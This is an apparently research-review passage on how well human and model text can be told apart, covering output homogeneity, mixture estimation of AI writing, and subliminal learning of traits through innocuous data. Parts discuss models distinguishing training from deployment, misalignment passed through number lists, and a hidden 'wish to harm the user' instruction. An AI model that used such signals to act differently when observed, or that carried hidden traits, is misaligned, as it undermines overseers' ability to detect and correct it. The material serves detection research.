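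Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, gave the judge several samples at once, all real or all generated. They illustrate this with a source of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. One imitator never produces a number below 0.2. Another covers the whole range but puts only 30% of its numbers in the lower half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the source, so a judge that sees one number can be right at most 60% of the time against either. With ten numbers, the best possible accuracy rises to 95% against the imitator with the gap and 74% against the other. A judge that sees several samples therefore pushes a generator harder to fill gaps in its range.

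The method worked well on images made of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. An ordinary GAN produced 79 of the combinations on average. When its judge was given two images at a time, the generator produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. The new judge had hardly any more parameters, so its size doesn't explain the improvement. In a harder test with a much smaller judge, the average rose from 79 to 485 with two images at a time and 667 with four.

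The second image helped because real judges are limited. An ideal judge would have accounted for the missing combinations without it. The same change could apply to Christiano's game. If Eva saw several of Arthur's outputs together, Arthur could no longer do well by repeating one convincing answer.

### How repetitive model output is

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 102 people with language models on three creativity tests. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an object such as a fork, to write a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and to name ten unrelated words. They collected answers from 22 models but used seven, each from a different developer, for the main comparison. The table gives the average originality of individual answers and the average distance in meaning between the answers of two people or two models.

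| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Distance, people | Distance, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Word chain | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated words | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models did about as well as people individually, but their answers were much more alike. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the reported effect sizes imply that the originality score on the unusual-uses test would correctly identify the source as human or model roughly 52% of the time, and the distance between two sets of answers would do so roughly 86% of the time. The wording of a single answer could reveal its source even when its originality score doesn't.

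The researchers tried several ways to remove the difference between models and people. Models tended to give longer answers, so the researchers adjusted the prompt to bring answer lengths closer together, and then compared only one-word answers. The distance was still 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible raised their distance on the full test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. The researchers also increased the randomness of the models' word choices, but according to PsyPost the output soon became nonsense.

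Since the seven models came from different developers, a company can't assume that buying episodes from several models will give it as much variety as human episodes would. Five models from the Llama family differed from each other about as much as the unrelated ones did. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on output diversity, describes the same pattern in a study called *Artificial Hivemind*. In that study, repeated answers from one model converged on the same ideas, and so did answers from separately trained models. It covered more than 70 models, according to KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'*.

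Moon, Green and Kushlev examined 2,200 college admissions essays in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as they added essays. Changing the prompts and the model's settings did not remove the gap.

In a preliminary analysis, *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024) scored about 200 essays per group for how widely they ranged in meaning. Single essays averaged 829.9 for people (standard deviation 8.2) and 826.9 for GPT-4 (standard deviation 3.9). When they scored sets of essays together, the human score rose much faster as the set grew. At 34 essays, their fitted curves put the gain over a single essay at about 5.1 points for people and 0.7 for GPT-4. A human sample chosen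 for ethnic diversity gained about 6.2.

Even one essay gives some evidence of who wrote it, mainly because GPT-4's scores are close together. An essay with a very high or very low score probably comes from a person. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported widths, an observer using only this score could be right about 69% of the time.

These experiments probably overstate how much repetition an observer would find in a typical demonstration corpus. In the creativity tests, every respondent answered the same few prompts. Applicants can also write about their own, differing lives, while a model given only the essay question has to invent a life each time. In a corpus where each prompt occurs once, repetition can appear only in what the prompts leave open, such as character names or the choice of examples.

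The models were also chat assistants, whose training goes beyond imitation. Dhingra cites an experiment in which essays that people wrote with such a model were less varied in meaning than essays written with a model trained only to predict text. This difference is to be expected mathematically, because training on demonstrations heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to something a person wrote. Dropping 9,500 of the 10,000 human plots would incur a large penalty, so a model fine-tuned only to imitate may repeat itself less than these results suggest.

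### People who start from a model's ideas

Human episodes can become repetitive in the same way if their writers consult a model. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could request ideas.

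Access to five AI ideas raised ratings of a story's novelty by 8.1% and of its usefulness, which included how publishable it seemed, by 9.0%. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were closer in meaning to the other stories in their group. For writers offered one idea, similarity rose by 10.7% of the range of scores among unaided writers, and for those offered five, it rose by 8.9%. The shift is modest, and an observer would need many stories to use it. Still, a corpus can lose variety even when people wrote every sentence in it.

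In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage at which stories lose variety. Each story passed through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or an AI agent at each one. Stories made entirely by AI were more creative but less diverse than stories made entirely by people. When a person did only the planning and AI did the rest, diversity increased and creativity stayed at the level of the all-AI stories, so a corpus made this way might pass a test for repeated plots. A person who only wrote the first draft or reviewed it made much less difference.

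### Why measures of diversity disagree

Some studies find that model text is more diverse than human text. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave the same exam question to 240 people and to four versions of ChatGPT, which wrote 30 essays each. The model essays scored higher on all six measures of lexical diversity (variety of vocabulary). In an average stretch of 50 words, people used about 38 different words and the models 41 to 45. The newer versions differed more from people than the older ones did. A classifier using the four measures that don't depend on length correctly labelled 70 of 72 test essays.

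This is compatible with the studies of repetition because it concerns variety within an essay, while they mostly measure variety between texts. If a model wrote every story with the same 300 words and used each word once, every story would have the highest possible lexical diversity, but the model's whole corpus would contain only 300 different words. People, by contrast, repeat words within a story but use different vocabularies for different stories.

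Kendro and colleagues' figures show a similar contrast. The standard deviation of the number of different words per 50 was 0.6 to 0.8 among essays by each ChatGPT version and 1.6 to 2.1 among essays by each group of people. Individual model essays had a more varied vocabulary than the human essays, but the amount of variety differed little from one model essay to the next.

A corpus can also have more varied words but less varied ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*. The later statements used more diverse words but expressed less diverse ideas, both between sentences of the same essay and between essays. Controlled experiments confirmed that using AI has this effect. Varied words tend to go with varied ideas in human writing, but the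 researchers found this link weakened or reversed in model writing. Raters judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of their vocabulary, even when they considered many essays together.

The result can depend on which aspect of the ideas a study measures. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model improve 1,375 student essays in three ways. The variance in the essays' scores for cohesion (how well their parts connect) fell by 70% to 78%, but the number of perspectives they considered became more varied. Asking the model specifically to strengthen the argument also made the depth of argument more varied. GPT-5 scored the essays, so some of this pattern may come from how it scores text.

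An observer who tests only vocabulary could thus conclude that a repetitive corpus is unusually diverse. Size can also mislead, because longer texts contain more distinct words and larger corpora contain more distinct plots. Comparisons therefore require texts of similar length and batches of equal size.

### Differences in what was asked

A corpus's mix of topics also reveals its source. Suppose 12% of human episodes and 8% of model episodes concern code. One code episode shifts even odds to only 1.5 to 1 in favour of a human source, and an observer who sees a single episode can be right at most 52% of the time. But 1,000 episodes from each source would contain about 120 and 80 code episodes. That difference of 40 is about three times the standard error of 13.4, the typical size of a difference due to chance. An observer who knew both rates and received one batch of 1,000 would identify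 its source about 98% of the time.

None of this need have anything to do with how people and models write. The developer may simply have sent more coding tasks to people. If q is the prompt and a the answer, the evidence from an episode splits into two parts:

log [m(q, a)/h(q, a)] = log [m(q)/h(q)] + log [m(a | q)/h(a | q)].

The term that contains only q depends on which tasks each source received, and the other term depends on how each source answered them. If a model imitated humans perfectly, the answer term would be zero for every episode, but the model's corpus would still be easy to recognise if its tasks differed from the humans' tasks.

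A difference in tasks can look like a difference in style. Suppose people and the model both use bullet points in 70% of answers about code and 20% of other answers, but code makes up 12% of the human answers and 8% of the model's. People then use bullet points in 26% of all their answers and the model in 24%. With 10,000 answers from each, that difference is more than three standard errors, and an analyst who ignored the prompts would wrongly conclude that people use bullet points more often on the same kind of task. The overall rates can even reverse the true difference. If the model used bullet points slightly more often than people on both kinds of task, at 72% and 21%, its overall rate would be 25.1%, still below the human rate.

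Giving both sources the same list of tasks won't prevent differences in topic mix if annotators can skip tasks. If 12% of the tasks concern code and people skip a third of those but no others, code makes up only 8.3% of what they complete. It stays at 12% for a model that answers everything. People may also skip the hardest tasks within each topic, which is harder to spot than a missing topic.

When a prompt leaves the subject open, the choice of subject is part of the response. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that as AI did more of the creative work on short stories, fantasy, mystery and science fiction became more common, and the stories drew less on personal experience. An analyst who adjusted for genre as if the task had set it would remove a real difference between human and model stories.

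Whether a difference in prompts is a confound depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how well a model imitates people should exclude the difference. Greenblatt's argument has to include it, which is why the argument assumes that training tasks look the same as the tasks a model meets in use.

### Classifiers that never queried the model

Research on membership inference shows how easily a difference in material can be mistaken for the effect being measured. Its benchmarks often compare older texts that a model trained on with newer texts that it didn't. Maini and colleagues had found that this spoiled one well-known test, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the problem was much wider.

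"Blind" classifiers, which read the texts but never queried the model, scored higher than the best published method with access to the model on all eight published benchmarks tested, though on some only slightly. Most of these classifiers just looked for particular words or dates. The table gives four examples. Except for the books, each figure is the share of training texts that a method found while wrongly flagging the stated share of other texts.

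| Training texts and other texts | Measure | Best method using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events, before 2017 and from 2023 | Found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Memorised books and books from 2023 or later | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers, all earlier months and March 2023 | Found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, February and March 2023 | Found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

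On the Wikipedia benchmark, checking only whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 onwards identified 52.3% of the training texts. For the scientific papers from all earlier months, the classifier used only the years of the works they cited.

The last row compares papers from adjacent months, which researchers chose to remove the effect of time. The blind result is weak, but the topics still differed between the two months. March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference with a deadline that month.

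Matching the two halves on average doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One benchmark of image captions was built by training a classifier to separate its halves and keeping examples that were hard to tell apart. Das and colleagues found that certain characters, including Russian letters, were still much more common in the training captions. Their blind method identified 8.9% of those captions at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best method using the model. As with the phrase that people never use, a rare feature can identify some episodes with confidence even when typical episodes look the same.

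The benchmarks can't establish that the other methods learned anything from the model, because the blind scores were higher and came from the texts alone. Those methods may still have learned something from it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes the same criticism of probes. A probe trained on two sets of texts will use anything that separates them, including their topics and dates.

Braun tried to correct for the surface differences between the two sets by subtracting an estimate of their contribution. The correction was largest where the sets differed most, but it was unreliable, with a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the random variation in the test it was meant to correct. When Braun allowed for this, the p-value of one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Adjusting a poor comparison afterwards is therefore a weak substitute for starting with comparable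 sets.

For demonstrations, the equivalent of a blind classifier sees the prompts but not the answers. In the code example, it would reach 98% accuracy on batches of 1,000 even if the model imitated people perfectly. A 98% score from a detector that sees complete episodes would therefore not be evidence of a difference in style. The near-perfect results of Ardoin and colleagues avoid this problem because people and models summarised the same BBC articles.

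## Knowing the mixture without knowing the source of each episode

Many demonstration corpora mix human and model episodes without labels. An observer can often estimate what share of the episodes a model wrote and still have almost no idea which ones they are.

An observer can know the mixture without knowing the source of each episode because many episodes can be used in two ways. The observer can learn from them how people and models write, then apply that knowledge to one new episode. This can raise accuracy to the single-episode limit, (1 + TV)/2 at equal odds, but no higher, because the limit already assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions. The observer can also judge many episodes together, which can exceed the limit, but only if the observer knows that they share a source.

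### Estimating the share of model text

Take the stock phrase that people use in 50% of episodes and the model in 55%. If the model wrote a fraction α of a corpus, the phrase should occur in a fraction

r = 0.50 + 0.05α

of the episodes, so an observer who counts it can estimate α as (r − 0.50)/0.05. With n episodes, chance moves r by about 0.5/√n. Dividing by 0.05 gives α a standard error of about 10/√n, which is 0.10 for 10,000 episodes and 0.01 for a million.

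With a million episodes split evenly, the observer can be fairly sure that the model wrote between 48% and 52% of them, yet each episode remains a 52.5% guess. If the observer knows α and both phrase rates, and the source of one episode doesn't depend on the source of another, then

P(model wrote episode i | all n episodes) = P(model wrote episode i | episode i).

The other 999,999 episodes helped to establish α, but they contain no further information about episode i.

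Knowing how many episodes the model wrote therefore gives little help to a developer who wants to remove them. If the model wrote 20% of the corpus and the developer deletes every episode with the phrase, the developer loses 51% of the corpus, and the model's share of the rest is still 18.4%.

Learning from a corpus helps more when some features are strong evidence on their own. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) compares abstracts from 2021 and 2025 in journals published by MDPI. The share containing "underscore" rose from 0.1% to 2.5%. If language models caused the whole increase, they account for 97% of the uses in 2025. The same calculation gives 74% for "enhance". A reader who knows these figures can judge an abstract containing "underscore" with some confidence, but very few abstracts contain it. The calculation is also crude, since it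 gives a probability of −0.83 for "thus", which became rarer.

### How the mixture changes a single judgement

An observer who knows α also knows which answer to favour when the evidence is weak. The statistician Herbert Robbins studied this effect in 1951 with a problem that *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) uses as an introduction. Each of many hidden values is either +1 or −1, and the observer sees each one with random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An observer who treats every case separately can go by the sign of the measurement, which is right 84% of the time.

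The measurements together reveal roughly what share p of the hidden values are +1. The best rule is then to answer +1 whenever a measurement exceeds

½ log((1 − p)/p).

If p is 90%, the cutoff falls from 0 to about −1.1 and accuracy rises to 93%. An observer who ignored the measurements and always answered +1 would be right 90% of the time, so most of the improvement comes from the uneven mix. If p is 50%, the cutoff stays at 0 and accuracy does not improve.

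The cases don't need to have anything else in common. One could be a butterfly in Ecuador and another an oyster in Maryland, as *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) recounts. The same paper gives the theorem behind this result, which is that if a rule judges each case only by its own measurement, its average loss over the whole collection equals its expected loss on one case drawn at random from that collection. The best such rule is therefore the best single-case rule for someone who knows the mix. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* credits Robbins with an example of a rule that comes close to this standard when there are enough cases.

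The stock phrase is much weaker evidence than Robbins's measurements, so it stops affecting the best guess once the mixture is even slightly unbalanced. If the model wrote more than 52.6% of the corpus, the best guess is "model" whether or not an episode contains the phrase. If the model wrote less than 47.6%, the best guess is always "human". The AUROC is 0.525 for any mixture.

### Mixture estimation with real text

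Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the peer reviews at AI conferences ChatGPT had written or substantially changed. They treated each sentence as a random draw from the mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the distribution of human sentences and Q that of AI sentences. To estimate P, they used reviews for the ICLR conference from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. For Q, they gave GPT-4 papers to review, with instructions like those that human reviewers receive.

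Sentences are too varied for anyone to estimate their probabilities directly, so the researchers looked only at which adjectives each sentence contains. Let p(t) be the share of human sentences that contain the adjective t. The probability of a sentence x under P is then approximately

P(x) = Π p(t) × Π (1 − p(t)),

where the first product covers the adjectives in the sentence and the second covers all the others. Q(x) is the same calculation with the rates from AI sentences. This treats adjectives as independent, which they are not, but the estimates were more stable with adjectives than with nouns, verbs or adverbs.

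The last step is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. That α maximises

Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

When the stock phrase is the only feature, this gives the earlier estimate, (r − 0.50)/0.05. The method doesn't require classifying any particular sentence as human or AI.

To validate the method, the researchers mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with AI reviews in known proportions from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions. For purely human reviews the method returned 1.6% to 2.4% instead of zero, so a very small estimate is weak evidence of AI text. Applied to real reviews, the method estimated the AI share of sentences at 6.5% for CoRL 2023, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. Reviews for *Nature* journals showed no significant increase.

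These estimates are for sentences. They rose to 16.3% for ICLR and 24.0% for EMNLP when the researchers used whole reviews as the unit. Having ChatGPT correct the grammar of human reviews raised the estimate by less than one percentage point. But when GPT-4 expanded a human reviewer's outline into a full review, the method counted the result much like a review GPT-4 had written from scratch, because it measures who chose the words, even though the ideas may be a person's.

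Liang and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if P and Q are known exactly and differ by some minimum proportion on every possible text. Their bound on the error is very loose. For the stock phrase and 10,000 episodes split evenly, it is greater than 1, although the actual standard error is 0.10.

### Why counting classified texts gives a different answer

An alternative is to classify every sentence and count those labelled "AI". Liang and colleagues tried this with four detectors, including a BERT model they fine-tuned on the same reviews. The table gives each method's estimate for mixtures of ICLR 2023 reviews and AI reviews.

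| True AI share | Mixture method | BERT | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR | Deepfake Text Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 11.3% | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 99.4% | 0.3% |

The largest error on ICLR reviews was 1.8 points for the mixture method and 6.2 for BERT. On reviews from other conferences, the largest errors were 2.4 and 11.2 points.

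Part of the difference comes from reporting the raw count. A classifier with false positive rate F and true positive rate T flags a share

F + α(T − F)

of the corpus. BERT's results imply an F of about 1% and a T of about 72%, so it missed more than a quarter of the AI sentences. Solving for α corrects for both kinds of error and turns the 8.0% in the middle row into 9.7%. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate the mix of subjects in a model's training data. It has a classifier label the model's output and then inverts the table of the classifier's errors.

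The correction fails if the error rates change. On a mixture of NeurIPS reviews that was 25% AI, BERT flagged only 13.8% of sentences, and the correction calculated from ICLR would put the AI share at about 18%. No correction works for RADAR, because it flagged almost everything regardless of the true share.

A method that estimates the mixture well isn't necessarily good at classifying single texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) tested the word-distribution method and a BERT classifier on descriptions of Japanese research projects. When used to label single texts, the word-distribution method was right 93.2% of the time and the BERT classifier 99.7%.

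### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The percentages from 2023 and early 2024 are now out of date. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) extends the method to consumer complaints, press releases and job postings, but most of the latest estimates are for scientific papers.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated the share of AI-assisted abstracts without generating AI text for comparison. They extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to predict how many abstracts would contain it without language models. In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these", against a predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract used the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts must have been AI-assisted. Sets of many marker words give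 higher minimums, and the researchers used the highest reliable one as their estimate.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted how often marker words occurred in each paper relative to its length. The same increase in marker words could come from many papers with a few extra each or from fewer papers with more. Similarly, if the stock phrase occurs in 52.5% of a corpus, a model that uses it in 55% of its episodes may have written half the corpus, or a model that uses it in 60% may have written a quarter. To distinguish between the two explanations, Saad and Ting used 392 papers whose authors said they had used a language model.

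In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied Liang's method to computer science abstracts. The method wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers from before ChatGPT to AI, so they corrected the later estimates for these errors. Pangram, which classifies one document at a time, flagged none of the earlier papers but gave higher figures for 2025. The table also includes results from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026).

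| Texts | Source | Estimated share with AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Holzwarth and colleagues | 77% in 2025; 89% in December 2025 |
| Biomedical abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues | 53% in 2025; 68% in December 2025 |
| Astronomy papers | Saad and Ting | 54% in 2025; 87% in the first half of 2026 |
| Korean journal abstracts | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* | 41.9% in 2025; 72.1% in 2026 |
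| Computer science, review papers | Elazar and Antoniak | 28.2% in 2025; 43.3% with Pangram |
| Computer science, other papers | Elazar and Antoniak | 18.9% in 2025; 23.3% with Pangram |
| Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | 26.9% in 2025 |

The biomedical and astronomy figures count papers with any detectable AI contribution to the wording, so they aren't comparable with Liang's shares of sentences. The latest figures for peer reviews depend heavily on how a detector distinguishes AI writing from AI editing. For reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, the detector EditLens classified 24% as fully AI-generated, while *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports 5%. Their estimates of the share written without AI are closer, at 44% and 34%.

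### Errors that a larger corpus doesn't remove

All these estimates depend on an assumption about how people would write without AI. If the observer assumed that people use the stock phrase in 50% of episodes when they actually use it in 51%, an entirely human corpus would appear to be 20% model text. More episodes would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, measured this error by applying Liang's method to papers from 2021. With one human baseline for all countries and fields, the estimated AI share averaged 4.4%. It was 9% for the United States and 17% for economics and management, but at most about 1% for Russia. Using a separate baseline for each combination of country and field reduced the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

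The baseline also changes over time. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found that papers at a conference on human-computer interaction had started to use longer words before their authors could have used ChatGPT. Saad and Ting therefore tried three assumptions about how astronomers' vocabulary would have changed after 2020, and the estimate for 2025 ranged from 54% to 80%. They also tested the method of Holzwarth and colleagues on neutral astronomy words such as "galaxy" and "redshift". It attributed 51% of the papers to AI, although there is no reason to expect language models to favour those words. This result is a serious objection to using the method on full papers, at least in astronomy.

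The AI side of the mixture is uncertain too. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two earlier studies estimated AI use at 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from about the same time, because they used different prompts and models to generate their AI text. Marker words also become less common over time. In engineering abstracts, according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), their frequency peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. A method that assumed a constant rate would mistake some of this change for a fall in AI use.

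### When corpus knowledge identifies an episode

The rest of a corpus helps to identify one episode if something connects that episode to others. The simplest connection is that a batch of episodes all came from the same source. In a batch of 50, the stock phrase occurs in about 25 episodes if people wrote them and 27.5 if the model did, with a standard deviation of 3.5 in both cases. The best rule is to answer "model" if the phrase occurs in 27 or more, which is right about 64% of the time. This is better than the 52.5% accuracy from a single episode, but a batch of 50 is still too small for a reliable answer.

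Every episode in the batch must come from the same source. If an annotator uses a chatbot for only some answers, the observer has to estimate the chatbot's share, and with 50 episodes the standard error of that estimate is 1.4. Since the share must lie between 0 and 1, the observer learns almost nothing about it from the phrase.

Earlier answers in a model's context work like a batch if the model knows they came from the same source as the current one. With an empty context, the limit for this phrase is 52.5%, even if the model trained on a million episodes. Training only teaches the model how the sources write, unless it has memorised that particular episode.

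The order of episodes can be much more informative than a small batch. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 episodes in the order they were written, and a model replaced the human annotators at an unknown point near the middle. An observer who knows there was one switch can estimate where it happened by choosing the point that best fits the pattern of phrases. The estimate will miss by about 300 episodes on average, so the observer will classify about 97% of the episodes correctly. If someone shuffles the same episodes, accuracy falls back to about 52.5%.

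Metadata, such as a date or an account's activity, changes the odds that a text is AI-written before the observer reads it. At ICLR 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 13.3% of sentences by reviewers who never replied to the authors, compared with 3.6% for those who replied at least four times. The odds of AI are about four times as high in the first group, whereas the stock phrase changes them by a factor of only 1.1. Still, a sentence from either group is more likely to be human than AI.

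Some metadata is informative enough to change the best guess about a paper's source. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea in 2025 were AI-assisted, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom. If these estimates are correct, an observer who knew only the country could guess that every South Korean paper was AI-assisted and that no British paper was, and be right about 85% and 72% of the time. It would be unfair to accuse anyone on this basis, because every paper from a country would get the same verdict. A date can be decisive, and Saad and Ting set the AI share at zero for papers submitted before 2020.

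An observer who recognises a demonstrator can connect an episode to others by the same demonstrator, even without a name or account number. Suppose the observer recognises the writer of an anonymous episode and has another 1,000 episodes from that writer's account. If the account has only one source, the observer can use the phrase to identify it 94% of the time, and the answer also applies to the anonymous episode. But if a model imitated the writer, the observer would match the anonymous episode to the imitated writer's account and give it the wrong source.

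## How training picks up signals too faint to read

Training adds up the effects of many episodes in a model's weights, so the model can learn from their combined evidence without comparing them side by side. Their total effect can change how the model behaves even if nobody can find anything unusual in any single episode.

### How gradients add up

Developers fine-tune a model by gradient descent. For each episode, the training program calculates a gradient g, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the episode's log-probability fastest. It then moves the parameters a small step η in that direction. As long as the total movement is small, n episodes change the parameters by about

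η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Most of each gradient is specific to its episode. Suppose the gradients along one direction average a small amount s, with random scatter of standard deviation σ. After n episodes at learning rate η, the model has moved about η·n·s in that direction, with a scatter of η·√n·σ. If s is 5% of σ, a single episode pushes the model in the direction of the average only 52% of the time. After 10,000 episodes, the consistent part of the movement is five times the scatter.

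This is the same √n growth as when an observer adds up log-likelihood ratios, and the two sums are closely related. Call the model in training the student, and suppose the episodes come from a teacher whose parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ. To a first approximation,

log [teacher(y | x)/student(y | x)] ≈ δ · g.

The left side is the evidence that the teacher, not the student, wrote the episode. The right side measures how far the episode's gradient pushes the student towards the teacher. Adding gradients across episodes therefore adds up evidence about the source.

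At the start of training, the gradients from the student's own text average zero if the student sampled it from its unaltered probabilities, because those probabilities must sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. Text from another source pushes the student towards that source on average. If the student wrote a fraction α of a corpus and people wrote the rest in answer to similar prompts, the average push is 1 − α times what human text alone would give. This average depends on the mixture, but it would be the same if the episodes were reordered, so it doesn't show which ones people wrote.

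### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that faint signals across a dataset can together carry a trait that no reader finds in the text. The researchers gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, that told it to love owls. They had this teacher model continue lists of numbers and filtered out any answer that wasn't a plain list in the required format. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. This student model named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did. As a second baseline, the researchers trained a control student on lists that the original model generated without the owl prompt.

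Results were similar for other animals and for trees, and when computer code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning replaced the number lists. A misaligned teacher could also make its student misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on the student and teacher having the same base model. Lists written by GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, extends the condition to "behaviourally matched" base models. In line with this pattern, Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough gradient step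 on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), an independent replication, gives the most detailed figures. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, which the researchers filtered and cut to 10,000. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

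The effect varied. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, and number lists worked better than chess moves. Ministral 8B was almost unaffected by any of the data. Some Qwen students became less likely than the control to name the teacher's animal, including those trained on lists from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers. Training also changed how Qwen answered in the animal tests, where the share of its answers that simply named an animal fell from about 99% to about 50%.

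Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate a teacher's number lists from control lists. Its AUROC was 0.53, and they concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable. Their conclusion may hold for single lists, but the student trained on 10,000 lists. If the classifier's small advantage is real, the √n formula for combining independent scores gives an AUROC of 0.77 for 100 lists and 0.99 for 1,000.

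Reading the lists was much less effective at picking up the traits than training on them. Cloud and colleagues asked models to classify the data and also tried in-context learning, in which a model sees examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. Neither method detected the traits reliably, and the researchers found no sign of them by eye.

### Reading the signal from probabilities

A model's probabilities can reveal what its answers miss. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, generated number lists with a chat version of Olmo 3 7B that had instructions to love either owls or trains. He then gave each list to the base model, the version from before chat training, under two different headers. One header described an assistant that loves owls, and the other an assistant that loves trains. The score of a list was

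log P(list | owl header) − log P(list | train header).

The AUROC was 0.62 for one list and 0.96 for the sum over 30 lists, and the second figure is almost exactly what the √n formula predicts. The table compares this method with asking GPT-4.1 and the chat version of Olmo which instruction was behind each answer. The table's figures are all AUROCs for sets of 30 answers.

| Hidden instructions | Type of answer | Base model's probabilities | The two models' judgements |
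|---|---|---|---|
| Love owls or love trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 and 0.68 |
| Love owls or love eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
| Love owls or no instruction | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.02 and 0.21 |
| Secretly wish to harm the user or no instruction | Advice | 0.94 | 0.36 and 0.48 |

The judgements behind the scores of 0.02 and 0.21 were informative but reversed. For the last row, Amram also instructed the model to act helpfully and filtered out any advice that a judge found harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. He also tried having the base model score each answer with the others in its context, but this worked less well than scoring each answer alone and adding the results.

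Amram's method requires a list of possible instructions to choose from. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the instruction without such a list. They proved that the teacher's own system prompt gives the lowest expected loss (negative log-probability) on the data of any possible system prompt. Under mild conditions, no other prompt does as well. The proof assumes unfiltered text and effectively unlimited data.

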